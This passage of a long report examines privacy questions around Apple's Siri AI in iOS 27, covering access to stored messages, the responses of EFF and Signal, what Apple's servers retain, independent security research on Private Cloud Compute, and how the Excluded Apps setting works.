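Apple had also extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. The original system ran entirely on Apple's own servers, which 9to5Mac called a key feature.

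Defenders can reasonably reply that Apple asks before it uses anyone's recordings for training, and that a user can choose "Not Now". Apple also announced the move to Google and described the protections there. Its 2019 changes gave users more privacy. And if Apple altered the software on its servers, the public log should show it.

But a log makes a change visible without preventing it. It also does not cover a change to Apple's terms, or a new feature on the phone that uses the index for something else. Apple would not have to collect anything new for such a feature, because the index would already exist. The critics are right that the promise can change, and it has. But they lack an example of Apple quietly putting people's stored messages to a new use. The changes so far are a good reason to read the terms after each update, but a weaker reason to refuse the feature today.

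### How large the dispute was

Most of the public reaction took the form of advice. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) was published on 18 September by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wanted clearer documentation and finer controls. Technology sites followed with their own guides, including *Siri can index more of your personal data* (Bonifacic, 2026) on 5 October. *5 Essential Siri AI Privacy Settings You Need To Change* (Adorno, 2026), published on 26 October, refers to "a slew of concerns about privacy". Ahmed's reassuring article appeared in the same weeks. Editors evidently expected readers to be worried, but the guides fell well short of a campaign against the product.

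Official reaction was even smaller, with apparently no lawsuit, legislator's letter or regulator's inquiry about Siri AI searching people's messages by early December 2026. European regulators may have had less reason to look at it because Apple had not released it on iPhones or iPads in the EU. They still had some reason, since Apple promised it to Europeans on Macs and the Vision headset in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

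Several legal cases about Siri are easy to mistake for challenges to this access. The $250 million settlement over Siri's late arrival offers eligible owners up to $95 each, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026), so it is easily confused with the $95 million case over recordings. In Illinois, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have brought proposed class actions against Apple and eight other companies under the state's biometric privacy law. MacDailyNews' *Apple among tech giants in court fight over voice data* (2026) describes the dispute as being about voice data used to train AI.

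The only official review to begin concerns the Apple Watch. Shortly before iOS 27 came out, Apple announced Siri Recap, which listens during the day and summarises what people say (Reyes, 2026, *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries*). A companion feature, Live Rewind, transcribes the previous 15 seconds when the wearer double-presses a button. Both were still in beta in December.

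For *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*, Cox (2026) tested the features in a café. The watch picked up strangers' conversations, including a mention of the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. New Hampshire's Department of Justice told Cox that its data privacy unit was "actively reviewing this matter" and had contacted Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office only invited consumers to complain, and California's did not reply. Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen said she had raised the watch features at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

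The law probably explains much of the difference. Many US states require everyone in a conversation to consent before anyone records it, so an official who worries about the watch can apply those laws. Unlike the strangers in the café, who had not chosen to tell Cox anything, a person who sends a text has chosen to give it to the recipient. Recording laws barely address how the recipient finds it again.

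## The case of digital-rights groups: clearer documentation and control for each app

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published its guide to limiting Siri AI four days after the release, but does not ask people to give up the assistant. In the guide, Klosowski called the new Siri far more powerful than the old one and "arguably more useful at surfacing details on your phone". Klosowski objected that this comes "at the cost of deeper access", and that the access is broad unless the user narrows it.

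Once someone turns on Siri AI, Siri and Spotlight share one interface, so pulling down on the screen to look for an app or a contact now also calls up Siri. By default, typing a question there searches Apple's own apps and any others whose developers take part, according to EFF's newsletter issue *Hey Siri, How Do I Limit AI Data Access?* (2026).

This search works only for people who turn on Siri AI, so Apple can fairly say that users agree to it. But they have to agree to everything at once, so someone who wants help finding hotel bookings in old email also lets the assistant search years of messages from a sister or a therapist. EFF wants people to be able to decide about each app separately, with enough information to decide sensibly.

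### Sending, receiving and missing documentation

EFF had set out most of its position before iOS 27, in a post about how Google's and Apple's AI features handle secure chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. The post treated sending and receiving messages as separate problems. Someone who dictates a WhatsApp message to an assistant has chosen to involve it, and the company behind the assistant usually receives at least a temporary copy of the text. Received messages are trickier because someone else wrote them. EFF argued that AI features that read or summarise notifications of these messages should do so on the device.

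Siri AI makes the two harder to separate. If someone asks it to answer a friend's question about Saturday, Siri may need to read the friend's message to write the reply, and may send that message to Apple's servers.

EFF also complained that Apple's and Google's documentation often did not make clear how the companies stored data from messages, what they could use it for or who could see it. Apple was clearer than Google. It stated that models on the phone produce its notification summaries, whereas EFF found no explanation of what Google collected when its Utilities feature read notifications. But Apple seemed to have explained its handling of notifications only in a press release, where few iPhone owners would look.

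Some of that post is now out of date because EFF examined a version of Siri that could not use Private Cloud Compute, which Siri AI can use. The complaint about documentation is less dated. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) reports that nothing on the screen indicates whether a Siri AI request stayed on the phone or went to a server. And if Apple's staff give developers different impressions of which indexed content Siri can use, ordinary users have little chance of working it out.

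EFF wrote that people lose privacy if they cannot control when a text leaves the device for AI processing, "whether that's to a 'private' cloud or not". Apple usually answers that its servers delete the text and that nobody can read it. Even if Apple proved every claim about its servers, it would not meet EFF's objection, because the user would still not have decided whether to send the text.

### What EFF asked for, and what Apple has done

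In the post, EFF asked device makers for better documentation and two new controls. The first was a permission for AI, like the existing permission for location, that would let people keep the assistant out of a particular app. EFF accepted that people who used it might lose some features. The second was a mode that uses only on-device AI, so that people would not have to work out which features rely on a server. Samsung already offered such a mode.

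On 26 October, Apple largely met the request for control over each app when iOS 27.2 added Excluded Apps, a list of apps that Siri AI may not use. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the list as one of the changes EFF had sought in its Encrypt It Already campaign. The settings at launch had been confusing, and limiting Siri's access to a single app had required several switches.

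Under the location permission that EFF had used as its model, an app has to ask before it can learn where an iPhone is. The list instead lets Siri AI use a participating app until the owner excludes it. This gives control to people who know about the setting, but it does not change the default that Klosowski described in September.

The same update also gave Siri AI access to more data. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* lists photos attached in Messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemails, and Safari's history and Reading List. It had previously been unclear whether Siri AI could use browsing history.

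Apple has not offered an on-device-only mode. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a June thread on its developer forum, someone asked whether an organisation could allow Apple's AI features only if they stayed on the device. The person noted that developers could now keep their own apps' AI requests on the device. An Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no such limit, although organisations can manage or turn off individual features. EFF still wanted the mode after iOS 27.2 came out.

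### The person at the other end

The phone's owner controls every setting described so far. People who write to the owner have no equivalent settings, even if they chose an encrypted app to limit who could read their messages.

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that runs the service cannot read it, and neither can anyone who intercepts it on the way. The recipient's phone then turns the message back into ordinary text for the recipient to read. An assistant on that phone can use the same text without breaking the encryption, if it has access to the app or the screen.

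Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that nobody can guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas of a chip that confidential computing relies on.) Their examples of secure messaging include RCS, the successor to ordinary text messages, which gained encryption between iPhones and Android phones in 2026. An Android owner who has never used an Apple product can therefore send an encrypted text to a friend's Messages app, which Siri AI searches by default.

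When a recipient's AI assistant reads a message, the sender will probably never find out. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University in Morocco, made this the central concern of CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*. Benamar wrote that people can refuse to give an assistant access to anything and still lose control of a message when it reaches someone whose assistant can read it. Benamar concluded that AI features should be off until a user explicitly agrees to them. That would protect senders less than it appears to, because the recipient would still be the one who consents. Callers who leave voicemails are in the same position now that Siri AI can draw on voicemails.

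How serious this is depends largely on where the assistant processes the message. Portnoy and Klosowski were rightly less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device. The friend already has the message, and software that finds it on the friend's phone doesn't share it with anyone else. Sending the text to a server involves another company, which the sender did not choose and the recipient may not have noticed. Apple's protections reduce the risk, but the sender still has no say in whether the text is sent.

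Even when all the data stays on the phone, an assistant can make a message last longer than its sender intended. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, lets people set messages to disappear. If the recipient asks Siri about one while it is on the screen, Siri's answer could remain in the conversation history after the message disappears. Recipients could always copy a message by hand, but they might not realize that the conversation history contains a copy.

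### What a messaging app can withhold

The simplest way for a developer to keep stored chats out of Siri's index is not to add them. Text on the screen is harder to protect because Siri can read it without the developer's help. In September, according to EFF's guide, neither users nor developers appeared to have a way to stop Siri from doing so.

In November, Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the app would block screenshots on iOS 27, which also stops Siri from reading messages on the screen. Whittaker argued that captured text leaves Signal's control and "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation".

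Signal's block is on by default, so it protects people who message Signal users better than Apple's Excluded Apps list can. The list protects a sender only if the recipient finds the setting and adds the app, whereas the block works once the recipient updates Signal, unless they turn it off. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, called the block "a useful new barrier".

The protection is still crude. Cluley noted in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* that it also stops people from taking screenshots of their own conversations for innocent reasons. Someone who wants to save a threatening message as evidence has to switch the protection off or photograph the screen with another device. Whittaker acknowledged that an assistant might also get at messages in other ways, such as through files stored on the phone.

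The block also does not cover every device in a conversation. Signal has found no reliable way to prevent screenshots on a Mac, so it advises Mac users to exclude the app in Siri's settings. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), one member of a group chat who uses a Mac, or who has turned the protection off, may expose the conversation to an assistant.

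Whittaker compared the problem to Recall, the Microsoft feature that Signal blocked on Windows in 2025. The comparison fits the iPhone only loosely. Recall continually takes screenshots, while Siri's on-screen awareness, as EFF describes it, lets a user ask Siri about what is on the screen. Reading one conversation on request exposes much less than recording all of them.

Whittaker wrote that Signal's developers had spent months investigating iOS and Android to learn what happens when AI features access an app's data, because the documentation did not explain it. This supports EFF's complaint better than EFF's own difficulties do, since Signal's developers build software for these systems and had a strong reason to find the answer.

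Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple, documented way to keep all AI features out of an app without making the app worse for its users. This would protect senders better than any setting on the recipient's phone, if it applied to everyone who used the app. But it would let a developer overrule a recipient who wanted Siri's help with messages, and a company with its own assistant could use it to block Siri for commercial reasons. Signal's screen block is a reasonable compromise because it is on by default and each user can turn it off.

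On 28 October, according to CircleID, Whittaker warned that independent developers were about to lose any ability to provide privacy. Signal announced its own block about three weeks later, which suggests that developers still had some ability to do so, although Signal depends on Apple to keep the screenshot control working. Apple did not immediately respond when the news site The Record asked about Signal's demands, but Whittaker was "cautiously optimistic" because Apple and Google were talking to Signal.

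### What tighter limits would cost

One objection to asking permission for every app is that people would tire of the prompts. Someone with sixty apps might approve the last fifty without reading, and would then have given the same broad access as before, with more effort. This objection doesn't apply to Excluded Apps, since people who never open it see no prompts. A middle course would be to ask only about apps that contain what other people have written, such as messaging and mail apps.

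Limiting access also makes the assistant less useful. Scientific American explained that Siri needs deep access to personal data to carry out tasks across apps, and each excluded app leaves it with less data to use. If a user excludes Messages, for example, Siri AI can no longer read messages aloud or reply to them. EFF accepts this loss and regards it as a sign that the setting works.

Calli Schroeder, who directs work on AI and human rights at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another US privacy group, said in a CNN article of 27 November that it may be impossible to build an assistant that knows more about its user and still preserves privacy. The article, which EPIC quotes in *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks*, describes a test of Siri Recap on the Apple Watch, not of searches of stored messages or email.

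CNN's reporter found Recap less intrusive than rival gadgets because Apple leaves out most names and details, but also found its entries often too vague to be useful. One entry about Thanksgiving plans, quoted in IT Brief's reprint of the article, *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), reads only "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". Apple cannot protect stored email this way, because a vague version of a hotel confirmation number is useless. It has to control where the text goes or which apps Siri can use.

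Apple mostly relies on controlling where the text goes. In June, it described Siri AI's architecture as "uniquely designed to protect users' privacy". If the design works as Apple says, a permission for each app would add little protection against Apple or an intruder. It would still matter to someone who wants the assistant to deal with travel plans but not family arguments. Apple added Excluded Apps six weeks after the release, which is hard to explain unless it accepts that some people want such a limit however well the servers protect their data.

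The on-device-only mode that EFF still wants would need a single switch and no prompts. People who turned it on would lose any feature their phone could not run by itself. On an iPhone 15 Pro, which runs a smaller AI model, that could be much of what makes the new Siri useful.

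## What Apple keeps and what outsiders can check

Federighi's promise that requests are "never stored" was about Private Cloud Compute, but other parts of the system do keep data. The Siri app saves conversations, Apple may store Siri's web searches, and people who agree to help improve Siri let Apple keep what they say to Siri.

### Saved conversations

In iOS 27, Siri has its own app, where people can reopen and continue past conversations. Siri keeps these conversations forever unless the user changes the Keep Conversations setting to 30 days or one year. The older Siri also kept a history on the device and could use it to personalise its answers, but it had no archive for people to browse. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* calls the saved conversations "a permanent digital diary" and slightly overstates the change by saying the older Siri forgot each question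 once it had answered.

Retention limits for Siri chats apply only if users choose one. Early reports had led people to expect a stricter policy. In May, The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* drew on Bloomberg's reporting and praised Apple for "defaulting to structured retention limits rather than permanent storage".

The conversations sync between a user's devices through iCloud. According to Tiny Core Studios (2026), a small blog that summarised Apple's June announcement, they are end-to-end encrypted. Apple says in its account terms that nobody except the user, "not even Apple", can read data protected this way. Other companies may own some of the data centres, but this matters little if only the user's devices can decrypt the conversations.

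Siri's answers can preserve the contents of a deleted email or a disappearing Signal message. If someone asks Siri what a solicitor's email said and then deletes the email, limiting Siri's conversation history to 30 days protects their privacy more than any promise about Apple's servers.

### The memory added in iOS 27.2

iOS 27.2, released on 26 October, gave Siri AI a memory of past conversations (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*).

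If Siri's memory only searches saved conversations, deleting a conversation should also remove it from the memory. If Siri writes separate notes about what it has learned, such as a user's allergy or a sister's name, those notes could remain after the conversation is deleted. Apple revised at least two privacy pages on the day of the update, one about search and one about improving Siri, but did not mention the memory on either.

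Apple may be working on a memory for Siri AI that does keep notes. *Apple May Be Teaching Siri AI to Remember People and Routines* (Quintet, 2026) reported that code in iOS 27.3 points to a "memory graph", a database that records how things are connected. *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context* (Levytam, 2026) said the graph would cover relationships, routines and health, but that key parts were unfinished. Apple has not announced it and may never release it. An organized record of someone's family, habits and illnesses would be more useful to a snooper than years of rambling conversation.

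### Web searches and transcripts

Apple's *Search & Privacy*, one of the pages it revised on 26 October, contains the clearest exception to "never stored". When a request requires information from the web, Siri may send all or part of the request to Apple, which may keep it. Apple attaches a random identifier that changes several times an hour, so the search is not linked to the user's account. Apple can use stored searches to train its search models, and may send a random sample of them to other search tools to evaluate its results.

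Apple says the information it receives does not include search results showing files or content on the device. This protects the text of an email, but a web search can reveal something private by itself. For example, if someone asks Siri whether it is safe to drink alcohol with the drug mentioned in a doctor's email, Siri might find the drug's name on the phone and then search the web for it. Apple could end up storing a question about that drug, though without the email or the patient's name.

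Users can turn off "Help Apple Improve Search", but Apple will still store searches made through Siri if the user has joined one of its programmes for improving Siri. Those programmes have their own switches in a different menu.

Apple's assurances about the older Siri also left out that it was keeping transcripts. In January 2025, Apple said that it did not retain audio recordings unless users opted in. Under its February 2026 notice on Siri and Dictation, Apple kept transcripts by default, even for people who had declined to share recordings, and might review some of them. It could use transcripts to train speech and search models, and could keep the ones it had reviewed beyond the usual two years.

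It is unclear whether this applies to Siri AI. Apple wrote the notice seven months before Siri AI came out, and the name appears neither there nor on the two pages Apple revised in October. But the search page lists two separate programmes, "Improve Siri & Dictation" and "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence". The February notice probably describes the older Siri, which presumably still runs on phones that cannot run Siri AI. Siri AI would then come under the terms Apple published on release day, which let Apple record the size and timing of a request but not its content.

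That reading fits Federighi's promise, but customers shouldn't have to infer it from the names of two settings. Apple could remove the doubt by stating that it keeps no transcripts of Siri AI requests unless the user agrees.

### What people agree to share

*Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, the other Apple page revised in October, describes what sharing involves under the older programme. Apple may store all of a user's interactions with Siri, including the audio, the transcript, Siri's response and any links the user opens from a web answer. Apple's support page *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* describes the same choice as letting Apple "store and review samples". Apple's reviewers may well look only at samples, but someone who read just the support page would not expect Apple to store every interaction.

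Including Siri's responses matters more now because an answer from Siri AI may quote a friend's text message, whereas the older Siri's answer might have been a weather forecast. If the newer programme is as broad as the older one, a user who joins it could give Apple copies of things that other people wrote.

Under the older programme, reviewers may also see information that helps them judge a response, such as the names of the user's contacts. Apple has promised since the 2019 recordings affair that only its own employees will listen to audio, but it makes no such promise about transcripts. It can keep the shared material for up to two years, or longer if its reviewers have examined it.

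Apple's *iCloud Analytics & Privacy* describes a separate option that lets Apple analyze data in a user's Apple account, including snippets of email, to improve Siri and other products. Apple says it first applies techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that analysts can find patterns across many people without learning much about any one of them. Refusing to share Siri recordings does not turn this option off.

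### When another company's chatbot answers

Private Cloud Compute does not handle requests that Siri passes to ChatGPT, so Apple's promises about its servers do not apply to them. OpenAI's policy determines how long the company keeps these requests and how it may use them. The Next Web reported in May that iOS 27 would let people add other chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, and each chatbot's developer has its own policy.

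Apple hides users' IP addresses when they send images to ChatGPT or Google's image search. But the image itself can still reveal personal information, such as a patient's name on a prescription label.

If someone uses the ChatGPT extension and has joined the older improvement programme, Apple may also store the recording and transcript of each request. It collects only limited information about ChatGPT's reply, such as its approximate size. The same question can therefore be in both Apple's and OpenAI's records, and deleting it from one would not delete it from the other.

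### What a court could demand

A court can make a company hand over only what the company has. The last column of this table is inferred from Apple's terms and the encryption Apple describes, not from actual cases.

| Material | Where it is | Who can read it | What a court could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved Siri conversations | The user's devices and iCloud | The user, and anyone with an unlocked device | Nothing readable from Apple, but the full text from an unlocked phone |
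| Siri's memory | Not stated on Apple's revised privacy pages | Unclear | Depends on where it is and who has the keys |
| Material shared to improve Siri | Apple or its service providers | Apple and its reviewers | Recordings and text, if Apple could tell whose they were |
| Web searches made through Siri | Apple or its service providers | Apple | Searches, with the same difficulty |
| Requests to Private Cloud Compute | The server, while it answers | Nobody, by design | Nothing from past requests |
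| Requests to ChatGPT | OpenAI | Depends on OpenAI's policy | Whatever OpenAI has kept |

The random identifiers would make it hard for Apple to find everything a named person had said to Siri. They would give less protection to someone who dictated a name and address in the same request as something private.

A court can also order a company to start keeping data. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until that September. A similar order for Private Cloud Compute would probably require Apple to write new server software and list it in the public log, where researchers could find it.

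Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the protections work, Google has no readable data to give and cannot change the software without Apple's approval. The question is therefore partly technical, and the answer depends on how well outsiders can check the servers.

### What researchers can examine

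Apple publishes the compiled software that its servers run and the source code for some of the parts most important to security. Researchers can run a slightly modified copy of that software on a Mac, in a virtual server called the Virtual Research Environment. They can send it requests, watch how it handles them, and compare each release with the public log. Apple pays people who report serious flaws.

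In July, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, captured the list of topics in Apple's security guide. The list included software for using tools, looking up images and producing speech. It also included a component that manages conversations with what Apple calls "bounded cross-request state", which means that the server can carry some information from one request to the next. Siri may need this to follow up on an earlier question, but it makes "stateless" a less exact description than it was when each request stood alone. The one-line summary of the component gives no time limit for keeping the information.

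The most thorough independent study, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), examined real devices communicating with Apple's live servers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues switched off security protections on a Mac, traced how its programs passed a request along, and then confirmed the findings on a research iPhone. The devices used the protocol that Apple had published.

The researchers also built a chat program that sent thousands of test questions to the servers between December 2025 and early March 2026. Each request left out all earlier questions and answers, so any sign of them in a reply would have suggested that the server was storing data. The researchers found no such signs, which is consistent with Apple's promise but weak evidence for it, because a server could save every request and never use one in a later answer.

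The researchers did find faults in the tokens that a phone uses to show it is entitled to use the service. The phone receives a long-lived pass and uses it to get a batch of one-time tokens for its requests. When the researchers restored a used token from a backup, the servers accepted it again, two to five times in all. The servers also accepted tokens alongside a pass from a different device, although Apple had said in its documentation that they would check that the two belonged together.

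Another weakness affects anonymity, because each token comes with an extra value that could reveal which requests used the same pass. Apple limits this risk by giving all the pieces needed to link requests only to the server that processes the request. Someone who controlled that server might be able to link several requests from one person, but still couldn't get the person's name from the tokens.

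None of these faults exposed the text of anyone's request, but one shows the limits of reading Apple's source code. The published code includes a check of the signature on the long-lived pass, so anyone relying on the code would have believed that the check was working. However, the live servers accepted passes whose signatures the researchers had erased.

If Apple offered reproducible builds, researchers could rule out some mismatches of this kind by compiling the published source code and confirming that the result matched Apple's program exactly. Apple doesn't offer them, and it has published only part of the source, so researchers have to analyse the compiled program, which is much slower. Reproducible builds would not reveal every difference, since a setting on a live server can turn off a check that is present in the program.

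Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests before Apple released Siri AI. They tested features such as summarising a text on iOS 26.2 and earlier Mac software, so their results support the underlying system but are not direct evidence about the new assistant.

### The flaw that attestation missed

Drinor, a researcher at the security company Sentry, used Apple's research environment to find the most serious published flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw, a way to write files to a server while it was starting up. Apple paid Drinor $150,000.

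When a server starts, a program called darwin-init downloads and unpacks software packages. At that point, the program has full control of the machine and the usual protections are not yet running. It did not properly check the file names inside a package, so an attacker could use a name that pointed several folders up to put a file outside its intended folder.

Drinor used this method to plant a settings file for the server's logging service, which then sent its records to a computer that Drinor controlled. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the records included which app had made a request, the type of task, the length of the prompt and the response time. They apparently did not include the prompt itself.

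A user's phone would still have accepted the altered server as genuine and sent it the request. Attestation confirmed that the server had the approved software, but did not cover the added file, which changed how that software behaved. Apple's argument depends on the phone refusing to use a server that has been tampered with.

The flaw was not easy to exploit, because an attacker would have needed "a privileged network position", according to Apple's official description, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026). Apple gave the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, fixed it, and disclosed it on 18 May, four months before Siri AI came out. Drinor tested the attack only in the research environment, and there is no sign that anyone used it on a live server.

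The episode is also the best evidence that publication helps outsiders check the system. Drinor could study it without Apple's permission, and Apple's published source code showed that the function meant to validate the packages' configuration was empty. That validation was one of the safeguards that might have stopped the attack.

Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, described this benefit to Scientific American in June. "Consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code," Schaub said, but by opening its systems to researchers and regulators, Apple "at least facilitates external validation of their claims". An iPhone can show its owner a record of the server software it has used, but hardly anyone could tell from it whether a request had been deleted. Most people depend on a few specialists to inspect the systems and on Apple to fix the problems they find.

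### Can an approved program keep a copy?

Even with perfect attestation, a phone could verify only which program a server was running. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) examined this limit through an experiment concerning Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photo came from a real iPhone camera. The system sends the raw photo to Private Cloud Compute.

They set up two servers of their own, with simplified versions of Apple's attestation and public log. Both processed photographs using programs on the approved list. One server deleted everything afterwards, while the other secretly kept a gradient for each photo, which is a record of how training on that photo would change an AI model.

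The user's software accepted both servers. They returned identical files for all 27 test photographs, so the user could not tell them apart. Yet Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photo almost perfectly from its gradient, which took up about 48 kilobytes.

The paper says its experiment is not evidence that Apple keeps photos or trains on them. The experiment starts with someone approving the dishonest program. Apple would have to put such a program in its public log and publish it within 90 days. A researcher might then discover what it did, but in the paper's model nobody examines the approved programs.

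The phone can't distinguish a program that deletes data from one that keeps a copy, so a researcher has to analyse and understand each release, including those that phones already use. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple restrict what its programs can store or send out, disclose anything they retain, and let independent experts verify these limits. Apple's design already includes some restrictions on storing and sending data. Independent confirmation that they work in each new release would be more valuable than another statement that they exist.

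### What the audits cover

Apple also commissions independent audits and publishes a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. The auditors examine how the company sets up its servers, continues to verify them and protects the information on them. In the report for the year to 30 April 2026, they found Apple's controls effective.

The audit is useful evidence that Apple follows its own procedures when it puts a server into use, which an outsider could not check with a copy of the software. But the auditors gave no assurance about Apple's AI services and did not examine the physical security that other companies provide at shared data centres. The year they audited also ended before Apple announced that it was using Google's data centres.

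### The servers in Google's data centres

Apple has promised researchers the same access to the Google-hosted servers. In its June post, Apple said it would publish all the software, provide research tools and let participants in its bounty programme use live servers in a research mode. Live access is especially important for these servers because few researchers have the Nvidia hardware needed to run the software themselves.

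Apple said only that an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow "later this year". The list of topics that ConductAtlas captured in July had no chapter on Google's servers. By early December, outside researchers had apparently published no study of those servers, although Siri AI had been available to the public for almost three months.

Users also need to know which servers handled their requests. A developer asked on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, what evidence would show where Apple had processed a particular request. Without it, someone who trusts the older servers but wants to wait for an inspection of the newer ones cannot tell which received an email.

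### Which claims still rest on trust

Outsiders have confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol to reach Private Cloud Compute, at least in the versions before Siri AI. They have also shown that the research environment is realistic enough to expose a serious flaw. Auditors have checked how Apple sets up and maintains the servers in its original system.

Researchers could check much more with the access Apple already gives them. They could find out what data the current software keeps during a conversation and when it deletes that data, which would test the promise most relevant to Siri AI. They could also check whether attestation now covers every file that can change a server's behaviour. To do the same for the Google-hosted servers, they would need the tools and access that Apple promised in June.

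Inspecting the servers cannot show what Apple does with the material it acknowledges storing. Users have to trust that its staff follow the rules for shared recordings, that it deletes those recordings on time, and that it does not try to link stored searches to the people who made them. Until someone independently examines how the Siri app encrypts saved conversations, users also have to take Apple's word that it cannot read them.

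## How far the settings limit what Siri can reach

An iPhone owner who doubts Apple's promises about its servers can try to stop Siri AI from reading certain material. This was hard in the first six weeks after the release, because the switches were in several menus and one of them probably did less than its users thought. Since iOS 27.2, users have been able to set most of these limits in a single list, but only for whole apps.

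### The App Access page

In the first version of iOS 27, the obvious place to look for limits on Siri's access was the App Access page in Settings. Apple's user guide page *Change Siri settings on iPhone* gave the steps: open Settings, tap Siri, then App Access, choose an app, and set the switch marked "Learn from this App". Other switches on the page controlled where Siri's suggestions for that app appeared, such as on the Home Screen or in notifications.

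Bonifacic promised Engadget's readers a way to restrict Siri's access to their data. On 18 October, Adorno (2026) told BGR's readers in *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* that they could limit how much personal data Siri used by turning off "Learn from this App" for each app.

Apple's user guide describes a narrower switch, which allows Siri to "learn how you use an app to make suggestions". Apple's example is an invitation that arrives in Mail, which the phone offers to add to the calendar. Finding a hotel confirmation in an old email is a different task, because it requires only that the email be in Siri AI's index, not any information about the user's habits.

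The switch's age also suggests that it has little to do with Siri AI's searches. Intego's *No, Siri’s “Learn from this App” setting is not sending your data* traces it to iOS 9, released in 2015. The phone tracked, for example, which apps someone opened at what time of day, and suggested those apps at the right moment. Intego, which sells security software, saw little reason to turn the switch off except to keep an app out of those suggestions.

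According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, EFF advised users in September to turn off another switch, "Show Content in Search," for each app. This makes more sense, since Siri AI finds stored content through the same index as Search. But Siri could still read a conversation that the user had open on screen.

Turning off "Learn from this App" therefore most likely stopped Siri from learning habits but not from searching the app. Apple's wording leaves some doubt. In an older version of its privacy notice, which Intego quotes, Apple told users to turn the switch off to stop apps "contributing information to personalize Siri", which might also cover apps adding their content to the index. Turning off the switch and asking Siri AI for something in that app would have settled the matter, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Siri AI could probably still search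 the apps of anyone who followed Adorno's advice before iOS 27.2.

The mistake was easy to make because Apple had put the switch on a page called App Access, and the matching section of the user guide is headed "Customize apps Siri has access to". Adorno's second mistake would have been more obvious to readers. The article's instructions for turning off Automatic Visual Look Up, which identifies objects in screenshots, end at the button that turns off Siri entirely.

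The same switch had already caused a scare under iOS 18. People on TikTok, Instagram and Bluesky claimed that it sent data from their apps to third parties, and one user was alarmed to find it turned on for banking apps. The Daily Mail then warned of two settings that it said let outside companies use people's data for advertising. Intego checked the claim and found that none of this data went to third parties, although some synced in encrypted form between a person's own devices.

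Intego conceded that the setting was vague and well hidden. On a Mac, people could reach it only by clicking a button that appeared to open a privacy notice. The viral posts exaggerated the danger of leaving the setting on, while Adorno's guide overstated how much turning it off would protect people.

### The list in iOS 27.2

MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026) reported that Excluded Apps replaced the App Access controls. The steps come from Kasiya (2026), in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, and the path through Settings matches the one in Apple's privacy notice:

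1. Open Settings and tap Siri.
2. Tap Excluded Apps, then Add Apps.
3. Tap each app that Siri AI should not use.
4. Tap the checkmark in the top-right corner.

To restore Siri's access to an app, the user returns to the list, taps Edit, taps the red circle beside the app, then taps Delete and the checkmark. This removes the app from the list but not from the phone.

Apple revised its notice *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* on the day it released iOS 27.2. The notice now says that excluding an app stops Siri from personalising the user's experience with information the app has contributed, taking actions in the app, and using the app's data to make suggestions elsewhere. The older version that Intego quotes included only the first of these assurances for "Learn from this App".

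The list also covers Search, according to MacRumors. Klosowski reported for EFF that the list blocks questions about the screen, so someone who excludes Signal can't ask Siri to pick out a detail from an open Signal chat.

Apple's notice doesn't mention the screen. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* points out that Apple's release notes describe the setting only as a choice of which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. Klosowski's account is specific enough to be believable, but people who exclude a messaging app for safety shouldn't have to learn from a campaign group whether Siri can still read it.

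The list combines the controls for Siri and Search, so it doesn't appear to let someone find old emails in Spotlight by typing a word from the subject line while keeping an AI model from reading those emails. Apple still provides separate switches for suggestions, so someone can turn those off for an app and still let Siri search it.

For apps built for older versions of Siri, Apple directs users to another switch, "Use with Siri", under Settings > Siri > Suggestions. Apple doesn't say whether adding such an app to the Excluded Apps list makes that switch unnecessary, so it is safer to use both settings.

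### Excluding Mail

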